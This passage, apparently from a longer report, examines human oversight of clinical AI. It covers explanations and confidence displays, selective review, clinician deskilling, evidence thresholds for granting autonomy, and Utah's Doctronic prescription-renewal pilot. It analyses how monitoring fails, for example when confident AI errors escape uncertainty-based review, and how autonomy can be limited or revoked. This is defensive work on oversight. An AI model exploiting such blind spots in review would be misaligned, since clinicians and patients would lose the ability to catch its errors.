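Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty. In 38 of them, features such as heatmaps, example cases or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. In 22, some styles of explanation increased mental effort or led users to rely on the AI too much. The counts add up to 60, so at least seven studies reported both kinds of result. They don't show how large the benefits and harms were.

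Explanations probably help most when they point to something the reviewer can check. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that people in manufacturing and medical experiments performed better with AI that explained its output than with AI that didn't. The explanations were heatmaps, which show people which part of an image to judge for themselves. A written argument is harder to verify, and the physicians in Yan and colleagues' study often preferred reasoning that had led to a wrong answer.

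When software recommends renewing lisinopril, a reviewer can check "potassium 4.2, tested 3 March" in seconds if it comes with a link to the laboratory report. An explanation such as "Renewal is appropriate because the patient is stable on long-term treatment" sounds sensible but gives the reviewer nothing to verify, and the software could produce it even if the potassium result had failed to load.

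Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), similarly suggest judging explanations by whether they help clinicians understand how the system works in practice, and warn that too much detail can create unwarranted trust. The compliance guide for European hospitals recommends "explainability dashboards" to counter automation bias, but the 22 studies are a good reason to test such a dashboard on wrong decisions before relying on it.

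Confidence scores help reviewers only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In Lester and colleagues' trial, the AI was typically no less confident when it approved the wrong drug. If the scores are informative, a hospital can also use them to choose which requests to review, whether or not reviewers see the scores.

### Reviewing everything, or only the least certain cases

*Balancing Innovation and Control*, a paper about the EU's AI law, accepts that human review of every output is not always practical and recommends matching the amount of oversight to the potential harm. Another approach is to review the cases where the AI is least certain.

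Suppose reviewers check all 2,000 renewal requests and catch half of the 20 errors. Ten get through.

Now suppose reviewers check only the 300 requests (15%) about which the AI is least certain. If those requests contain 60% of the errors, that is 12. With more time for each request, reviewers might catch 80% of these, or 9.6 a month on average. That would leave 10.4 errors undetected: 2.4 that reviewers missed and 8 in requests that nobody reviewed.

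The two arrangements let through almost the same number of errors, but the second requires 85% fewer reviews. In the time needed to review 2,000 requests for one minute each, reviewers could spend nearly seven minutes on each of 300. If they rejected correct decisions as often as participants did in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, needless rejections would also fall from 326 a month to about 47.

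The result depends heavily on whether the AI's uncertainty is informative:

Errors getting through = 20 × (1 − share of errors in the reviewed group × share of those that reviewers catch)

| Share of errors in the least certain 300 | Errors in the 300 | Errors caught (80%) | Errors getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (uncertainty is uninformative) | 3 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| 40% | 8 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
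| 60% | 12 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 90% | 18 | 14.4 | 5.6 |

Selective review stops more errors than full review only if the 300 selected requests contain more than 62.5% of the errors. If the AI's uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes, selecting requests by uncertainty works no better than picking 300 at random, and nearly 18 errors get through.

The 80% catch rate is also an assumption. If reviewers still caught only half of the errors they saw, 14 would get through. Their catch rate might improve because 4% of the selected requests would be wrong instead of 1%, giving them more reason to stay alert, but we can only guess by how much.

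A silent trial can measure the share of errors in the least certain group, but one month is too short. If 12 of that month's 20 errors fell in the group, the true share could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. Between about 7 and 14 errors could then get through, a range too wide to show which arrangement is better.

The AI may also make its most dangerous errors with high confidence. If the software treats a missing potassium result as normal, the gap won't lower its confidence. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares people who oversee AI by waiting for it to refer cases to a school principal who doesn't know about a problem until a student appears at the office. Fixed rules, such as sending every request with a missing blood test to a clinician, can catch some of these errors. Auditing a sample of the confident decisions would show how often they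 were wrong.

A hospital that adopts selective review to save time also delegates the unreviewed decisions to the system, which changes the system's autonomy level. The other 1,700 renewals take effect without anyone approving them, so the service operates at A3 for those requests.

### More time, a second reader and planted errors

Giving reviewers more time ought to help, but the studies described here don't show how much. A hospital could test this by giving reviewers the same expert-reviewed requests and allowing some reviewers one minute per request and others five.

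Strong and colleagues cite a study in which AI for detecting bleeding in the brain worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. In the renewal service the roles are reversed, and a human checks the AI's work. The closest match in their review is 11 administrative and documentation studies in which a person signed off the AI's draft or suggestion. Only four measured the quality of the output against a correct answer.

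Adding a second human reviewer could halve the number of missed errors, but only if the two tend to miss different ones. If each reviewer independently catches half of 20 errors, about 5 get past both. If both catch the same 10 because the other 10 depend on information missing from the screen, the second reviewer catches no additional errors. A better choice would be someone with different information, such as a pharmacist who can see what other doctors have prescribed.

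Ong and colleagues recommend training clinicians in simulations where the AI fails, to practise deciding when to override it. They also suggest "surprise breaks" from AI. They draw on aviation, where European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. The proposal is plausible, but they don't present a trial showing that clinicians catch more AI errors after such training. Since a course on evaluating AI output did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial, practising with AI failures seems more promising than lectures alone.

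A hospital could also plant errors among the live requests. If it added 20 invented bad renewals a month to full review, reviewers would meet an error about once in every 50 requests instead of once in every 100. After five months, the hospital would have the 100 or so wrong decisions it needs for a useful estimate of the catch rate, without rechecking every real request. It would have to keep planted orders from reaching a pharmacy. It should also base the planted errors on real failures, since obvious ones would inflate the catch rate.

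### Whether clinicians lose skill when they mostly check

Reviewers can catch errors only if they still know how to do the task. AHRQ warns that relying on automation for a long time can weaken clinicians' ability to work without it, a process called deskilling. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer.

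In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

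Before the AI was introduced, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a clear difference remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so other changes could explain some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers also had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed.

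The results with AI are another reason for caution. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, also below the 28.4% from before its introduction. If they had become less skilled only at working without AI, we would expect detection with it to be at least as high as before. Deskilling could still partly explain the decline, but so could a change in the patients.

In a reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation" as another interpretation. An endoscopist who can rely on the AI to spot growths may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel surface. They considered this harmful only if institutions failed to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, and recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that their study was meant to generate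 hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the effect was real.

A later prospective trial in Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

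| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's results after the AI was removed differed clearly from their results before it was introduced, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. For experienced endoscopists, the uncertainty range allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the size of the Polish result. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

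Early AI use might even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so it isn't conclusive. Ong and colleagues worry about the opposite outcome, "never skilling", in which trainees who always have AI don't learn to reason without it.

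The evidence that AI causes deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. Deskilling is even less certain in prescribing, which depends more on knowledge and judgement than on visual search. A simple precaution would be to give each prescriber some ordinary renewals every month with no AI output. This would keep them in practice and let the hospital see whether their unaided decisions were getting worse.

### When to defer to the AI and when to check it

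*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion article in JAMA, argued that AI may do better without a physician on some medical tasks. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures carries the article on its website. According to Medical Economics, the article cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI alone and worsen them when the AI was better.

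The Barrett's study fits this pattern, since the AI alone was right more often than the endoscopists were with its help. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI can do better on complex medical reasoning tasks than people who have access to the same AI, although such tasks don't reflect the full breadth of clinical practice.

Review can do harm when reviewers reject right decisions as well as wrong ones. If reviewers catch half of the AI's errors and every rejection stands, review makes more decisions wrong than it corrects when the number of right decisions they reject is more than half the number of the AI's errors.

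| AI's error rate | Errors corrected (of 2,000 requests) | Share of right decisions reviewers can reject before review does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 200 | 12.5% |

When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who rejects more than about one in 200 of its correct decisions lowers overall accuracy, but when it is wrong 20% of the time, even a fairly error-prone reviewer raises overall accuracy.

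The table counts all mistakes equally, which makes review look worse than it often is. A needless rejection may only delay a renewal by a day, while a wrong renewal could put a patient in hospital. Wu and colleagues' weights treat severe harm as 24 times as bad as mild harm. If the same ratio held between each error that review caught and each needless rejection, reviewers of the example service could reject up to 12% of correct decisions before review did net harm. The pilot's participants rejected 16.5%, so review at their rate would still do net harm.

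Deferring to the AI makes most sense where local testing shows that it is more accurate than the reviewers and its remaining errors are mild. Close scrutiny makes more sense where the AI is often wrong, where an error could be severe, or where the clinician has information the AI lacks. These conditions can differ between patients on the same drug. For lisinopril, a hospital might reasonably defer to the software when the patient has a complete record and a recent normal potassium result, but ask a clinician to check the request when the patient came home from hospital last week with a new list of medicines.

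## Deciding how much the AI may do alone

A hospital can decide in five steps whether to let the software renew lisinopril by itself for some patients but not others. It names the task and the action, lists the worst plausible errors, sets the evidence it needs, limits the scope to what that evidence covers, and writes down in advance what will reduce or end the system's authority. Setting the evidence requirement before looking at the results helps, because a hospital that has already bought the software will be tempted to judge them good enough.

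### The task and its worst errors

"Prescription renewal" is too broad a task to approve, but a group of clinicians could list what might go wrong with "send an unchanged 90-day lisinopril order to the patient's usual pharmacy". Refusing a request carries different risks from approving one, so it needs a separate decision. A hospital might let the software approve requests alone but have a clinician confirm every refusal, which takes little time if refusals are rare.

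For each error on the list, the hospital then considers whether anyone could put it right. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that competence is necessary but not enough to justify giving authority to AI that moves or touches patients, such as a robot that repositions someone in bed. The AI's authority should also depend on whether people could detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and limit its consequences. If an action fails these criteria, the hospital restricts it, redesigns it or refuses to authorise it.

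Liu and Liu wrote this for physical action, and nobody has yet tested it, but the criteria carry over well to prescribing.

| Plausible error | Who might notice | Can anyone put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Renews lisinopril despite high potassium | Perhaps nobody, since the patient may feel well | A pharmacist can cancel the order before the patient collects it. Nobody can reverse a fatal heart rhythm. |
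| Renews a drug the doctor has stopped | The patient or pharmacist, if either knows | Usually, if someone notices within days |
| Refuses a sound request | The patient, on running out of tablets | Usually, with a same-day renewal |

Errors by software are harder to contain than errors by people, because one fault can affect many patients before anyone notices. A daily cap on autonomous orders would limit the number of patients affected, as would a rule against the AI renewing an order twice in a row without a clinician seeing the patient.

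### How many clean cases are enough

If clinicians check 250 of the AI's decisions and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero.

If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that one case is free of serious error is 1 − p, and the chance that all n cases are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

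(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 cases without a serious error, the bound is 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. The example service handles 2,000 requests a month, so this result is compatible with up to 24 serious errors a month.

Excluding a rate of 0.1%, or two serious errors a month, takes about 3,000 clean cases. A single serious error raises the requirement considerably.

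| Serious errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to exclude 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 6,300 |

The hospital should set the number of cases before testing starts. If it keeps adding cases until the bound falls below its limit, it will pass unsafe software more often than the nominal 5%. The test will also often fail safe software. A system that makes a serious error once in 2,000 requests on average is twice as safe as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without one.

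The rule also assumes that checkers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles, and 250 cases with no serious errors noticed are compatible with a rate of 2.4%, or 48 errors a month. Routine approvals at A2 are therefore poor evidence for moving to A3.

Another weakness is that the requests may not be independent. Three thousand requests from one month may all use the same laboratory format and software version, so they provide no evidence of what happens when either changes. In that respect, 3,000 requests spread over six months and several clinics are better evidence than 3,000 from one clinic in six weeks.

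Pooling different drugs or groups of patients can hide a problem. Suppose only 60 of the 3,000 clean cases came from patients with kidney disease. The bound for those patients alone is 5%, compared with 0.1% for all 3,000 cases. If the software made serious errors in 2% of their requests, there would still be a 30% chance of seeing none in 60. At that error rate, a hospital that relied on the pooled figure and opened the service to a kidney clinic with 500 requests a month could expect ten serious errors a month.

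Some pooling of evidence across drugs is reasonable. Lisinopril and ramipril belong to the same class and need the same blood tests, so much of the evidence about one applies to the other. Much less of it applies to an antidepressant, where the danger may lie in something the patient hasn't told anyone.

At 2,000 requests a month, the service would produce 3,000 cases in six weeks, and clinicians would need 150 hours to check them at three minutes each. But a drug with 40 requests a month would take more than six years to reach 3,000. The hospital then has to accept weaker evidence, rely on fixed rules that block the worst errors, or leave the drug at A2, which seems right for a drug like lithium.

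### Writing down the limits and the reasons for them

Liu and Liu propose two documents for this in their article on the five autonomy levels. The Liu and Liu "automation scope of practice" records what the system may do and under what conditions. The name borrows from the rules that define what a nurse or pharmacist may do. An invented entry for the example service might look like this:

| Item | Lisinopril renewal |
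|---|---|
| Permitted action | Send an order at the current dose for up to 90 days |
| Patients | Adults on the same dose for at least a year, with no hospital stay in the past 30 days |
| Required information | Potassium and kidney results from within the guideline interval, and a current medicine list |
| Escalate | Any missing, abnormal or contradictory result |
| Not permitted | Changing a dose, refusing a request, or renewing twice without a clinician seeing the patient |
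| Limit | 40 orders a day |

The "autonomy safety case" justifies that permission using evidence from the particular deployment and an account of the remaining risks. Safety cases have long been used in industries such as nuclear power and rail, where an operator has to argue in writing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For lisinopril, the argument might be that the software made no serious errors in 3,000 checked requests, that ordinary code blocks any order without a potassium result, and that a pharmacist sees each order before the patient does. The safety case would also list the remaining risks, such as a patient starting ibuprofen without telling anyone.

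The two documents are most useful together. If the evidence in the safety case came only from adults on a stable dose, the scope shouldn't include anyone else. If the pharmacy stops checking orders, part of the safety case's argument no longer holds, even though the software is the same.

Liu and Liu therefore also provide for withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that support it fail. The hospital has to turn that into specific triggers. For the example service, they might be:

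- **One severe error traced to the software:** stop autonomous renewal of every drug that depends on the same check.
- **More errors in the audit sample than the agreed limit:** return the drug to A2.
- **A software update or a change in laboratory format:** return to A2 until the system passes its tests again.
- **No clinician available for escalated requests:** stop accepting new requests.

The conditions for stopping the service should be written down before launch, because stopping is harder to justify once the service has run smoothly for months. By then, patients expect a quick renewal, and the disruption from stopping is obvious while the harm from continuing is uncertain. The document should also name someone who can stop the service without asking the people who bought it.

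Returning to A2 also requires staff to review requests. A clinic that has cut its review hours can't really withdraw the system's autonomy, because its only options are to close the service or let reviewers approve requests without reading them.

Zabolotnii and colleagues propose a simpler progression. Their system at first only watches and raises alerts, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes a limited direct part in clearly defined work under continued supervision. They insist that each step should require evidence, and reject the idea that good performance leads naturally to more authority. Some of the group work for the company healthPrecision, so this is partly a developer's view, but the requirements are stricter than many developers would choose for themselves.

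The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar position in the framework it released in October 2026. According to Vaidya (2026) in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, the framework's central principle is that AI agents performing clinical functions must have evidence behind them and maintain high-quality performance. The second requirement means that a system can lose its authority if its performance declines. Four questions put the principle into practice. They cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. Bruce describes them as guiding liability and licensure.

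These questions match the steps above fairly closely, but they are a professional body's policy, not law. Vaidya notes that industry groups are writing such guidance because there is no federal regulation. The AMA also represents physicians, whose work and income are at stake, so the limits it wants deserve a close look, though a demand for evidence would be sound whoever made it. In separate policy on decision support tools, the AMA has promised to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for validation and transparency. It would help if those standards specified how many clean cases a given task requires.

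### What prescribers say they would accept

Whether an AI's autonomy is justified or premature depends partly on whether clinicians agree to it, and there is now some evidence of prescribers' views. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. Three-quarters of the respondents were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners.

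Support for letting the AI act alone was highest, at only 23.5%, for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. Support for the same renewals was 14% for patients with complex conditions. For new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs, support was 5% or less and opposition was above 83%.

LaRocco and colleagues argue that autonomous prescribing needs at least three features, and used the survey to test support for them. The first is escalation based on calibrated confidence. The system's stated confidence must match how often it is right, and the system must stop and hand over the case when its confidence falls below a threshold. Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without this feature.

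Respondents also rated two systems against one that never escalates, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better for patient safety. The system with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06. Respondents apparently thought unreliable escalation was worse than none, perhaps because people would trust it. No single body had majority support to set the threshold, but only 5.3% of respondents would leave it to AI companies.

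The second feature is what the clinician sees after an escalation, which depends on why the system is unsure. The case itself may be ambiguous because several treatments are reasonable and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one (aleatoric uncertainty), as might happen when a patient's potassium is at the very top of the normal range. Or the system may have data on too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty), as might happen when a patient has a rare metabolic disease.

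| Preferred display | Ambiguous case | Unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Respondents' preferences shifted as LaRocco and colleagues predicted, but even in the unfamiliar case, fewer than half wanted the system to withhold its recommendation. The distinction also helps only if the software can tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. LaRocco and colleagues point to technical methods for this but note that large language models tend to be overconfident.

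The third feature is a record of the reasoning and confidence behind each decision, which LaRocco and colleagues connect with liability. Respondents read four scenarios in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the AI had prescribed, and rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. On average, they held organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than individuals in all four. The gap was smallest when the AI had low confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician agreed with the AI. Patients were rated least responsible in every scenario, even though they had consented to the use of AI.

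The survey doesn't quite support the claim in the paper's abstract that clinicians accepted liability only when this kind of transparency let them make a decision under acknowledged uncertainty. LaRocco and colleagues never asked respondents whether they would accept liability on those terms, and they acknowledge that they tested this point only indirectly. In the scenarios where the AI revealed its confidence, a clinician had also reviewed and approved the prescription, so respondents may have held the clinician responsible just for approving it. The clinician's rating fell by only 0.16 points when the AI escalated with high confidence instead of low.

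The larger problem is that LaRocco and colleagues were surveying support for their own design. Few clinicians would prefer a system described as badly calibrated, and support for escalation doesn't show that escalation prevents harm. Most respondents also came from one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The survey is stronger evidence that prescribers will resist autonomy without escalation than that they will welcome autonomy with it. LaRocco and colleagues accept this and call their conditions necessary but not sufficient.

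They also argue that a system meeting these conditions would look more like heavily supervised decision support than an autonomous agent. This is true only of the cases the system escalates, because the rest remain at A3.

One respondent warned that prescribers who don't see renewal requests may lose track of how often a patient is coming in and when a follow-up is due. Checking individual orders would not reveal this problem. A hospital could deal with it by having the software report overdue visits, but only if somebody had included this risk in the list of errors at the start.

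### Precedents from eye screening and chest X-rays

Autonomous prescribing has almost no track record. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial, in which an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a complication of transplants and physicians could veto its prescriptions. Autonomous diabetic eye screening has a much longer record. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, without needing a clinician to interpret the images.

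The trial behind that decision was *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites and compared the software with an expert reading centre that used more detailed imaging. In the 819 people with complete results, sensitivity (the share of people with more than mild disease whom the software detected) was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. Specificity (the share of people without it whom the software cleared) was 90.7%. The goals set in advance were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

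Missing one diseased patient in eight would be alarming in a renewal service, but it was acceptable in eye screening, partly because a missed patient should be tested again within a year and partly because many patients otherwise have no eye examination. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those given a referral. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw a specialist.

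Combining the two trials gives a rough estimate of how many patients would see a specialist with and without the AI. Of 100 young people with diabetic eye disease, about 22 would see one after a referral alone. The AI would miss about 13 and flag about 87, and if 64% of those flagged followed up, about 56 would see a specialist. This assumes that the software is as accurate in young people as it was in the adults in the pivotal trial.

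This kind of software has performed less consistently outside trials. In 2021, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues tested seven retinal screening algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, but the researchers did not name which algorithm was which. One product's authorisation is therefore a poor guide to another's accuracy, and a hospital still needs results from its own cameras and patients.

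Chest X-ray reporting in Europe uses a narrower form of autonomy. In 2022 ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the CE mark that allows its sale in the European Union. It issues reports by itself only for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and radiologists report the rest. This divides the work by patient, as Jia and colleagues recommend.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, estimated how a commercial tool of this kind would handle the X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports had caught 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. This caution meant that the tool cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the whole workload.

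The tool looks safer when judged by its sensitivity than by the share of its reports that would be wrong. It would have reported 130 X-rays as normal, and 10 of those (8%) were abnormal, one of them critically. With one critical miss in 130 reports, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such misses is about 3.6%. The share of wrong reports would be lower in a clinic where most X-rays are normal, which is another reason to measure it locally. The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the tool.

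For renewals, the X-ray tool is probably the better model because it acts only on the cases where its confidence is highest and leaves the rest to people, whereas the eye software gives an answer for every patient with usable photographs. A renewal service that handled 8% of requests alone would disappoint its buyers, but it would be a sensible start.

### Moving too slowly or too soon

Continuing to require a clinician's approval delays sound renewals, and reviewers can overrule a system that is more accurate than they are. A hospital that demands 3,000 clean cases for every drug may keep a safe service out of use for years.

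Granting autonomy early exposes patients to errors too rare for anyone to have counted. Vaidya points out that an agent working through several steps without oversight could cause significant harm before a clinician can intervene. After 250 clean cases, the example service could still be making up to 24 serious errors a month, and at A3 no reviewer would be there to catch them. Delays are easier to see than these errors because they show up in waiting times and complaints, whereas a patient who collapses from high potassium may never be recorded as a case of AI error.

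A limited start can reduce both. Suppose the hospital lets the software act alone on 200 low-risk requests a month, and a clinician checks every one the same day. At the 1.2% bound, that would mean two or three serious errors a month instead of 24, and the clinician may catch some before the patient takes a tablet. Most patients in that group get their renewals without waiting, and the hospital learns how the software behaves when its decisions take effect. Because of the checks, clinicians save no time at first, so a hospital that needs to free up their time immediately will be tempted to skip them.

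How long to continue that way depends partly on what patients would get without the AI. In the eye trial, most of the young people given a referral had no examination, so an imperfect test was well worth having. A patient who asks for lisinopril will usually get it from a physician a day or two later, so the hospital can wait for better evidence. The case for moving sooner is much stronger in a clinic where renewals take three weeks and patients regularly run out.

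## Utah's prescription renewal pilot

New patients in Utah may wait several weeks or months for an appointment, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which gives some support to the argument for moving sooner there. The state is testing AI prescription renewals with Doctronic, which offers a free AI health assistant and sells video visits with physicians for $39.

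The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed a 12-month contract in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced it in January as an evaluation of "autonomous AI for prescription renewals". Under the contract, set out in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the division agreed not to penalise Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

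### What the AI may renew and who checks it

A patient who wants more lisinopril creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks the details against Surescripts' records of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses, other medicines and any blood tests the patient should have had. If it finds no problem, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days at the same dose. Otherwise it passes the request to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts can send the renewal back to one.

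The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original contract lists 192 drugs that the AI may renew, including antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and lisinopril. Regulators said pain medicines were excluded, according to Sheppard Mullin, but the list contains ibuprofen, naproxen and a headache drug that includes butalbital, a barbiturate.

The contract sets out three phases of review. The last column gives the autonomy level that each would have on Liu and Liu's scale.

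| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the order reaches the pharmacy | A2 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | A3 |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | A3 |

The AI starts to issue renewals by itself only in phase two. Every order still carries a physician's name, but that physician may not have seen the request. The contract protects these physicians from the division's penalties for relying on the AI in this way.

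Sheppard Mullin reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the original contract required review for 250 patients in total. That averages 1.3 patients for each of the 192 drugs, so the AI could have begun renewing some drugs on its own before a physician had checked any of its decisions about them.

The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the original list, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all nine have advanced.

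That is a considerable improvement, but by the rule of three, a group with no serious errors in 250 prescriptions could still have a true rate of up to 1.2%. The groups may also be too broad. The original cardiovascular class includes lisinopril as well as statins, which lower cholesterol. If most of the 250 prescriptions were for statins, they would provide little evidence about whether the AI can handle a high potassium result.

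The original contract also sets no minimum score for the things it measures in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. Utah's second pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, does set one. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. But a fixed threshold gives a company's own physicians a reason to agree with the AI, so it works best with outside reviewers.

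### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months of phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

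Per 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician approved | 655 |
| Only the second physician approved | 43 |
| Neither approved | 22 |
| **AI passed the request to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| Physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician questioned roughly 65 of the 720 recommended renewals. These were not necessarily errors, because according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physicians wanted additional information, such as laboratory results. A patient whose potassium turned out to be normal, for example, could still have had the renewal. But the system fails the check for missing information whenever it recommends a renewal without a result the physician considers necessary.

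Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The original plan was to end phase one after 250 patients, so there may have been fewer. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 180, and about five of those were approved by neither physician. The true share of recommended renewals that neither would approve could then plausibly be from 1% to 6%.

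The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have been honest but work for a company whose product advances if they agree with it. They reviewed decisions the AI had already made, using information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the AI and the physician could both miss the same drug interaction and count as agreeing.

The 97% figure has another problem, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the approval rate but never lower it. Suppose a second physician had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 59 of them (9%). Both physicians would then have approved only 596 of the 720 renewals, or 83%. The 9% is a guess, but the example shows how much the approval rate depends on which cases get a second review.

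In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, State of Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The second readings in the published results cover only disputed renewals, and the second physician agreed with the first on only about a third of those. To measure how often physicians agree on renewals in general, pairs of them would have to independently judge a random selection of requests.

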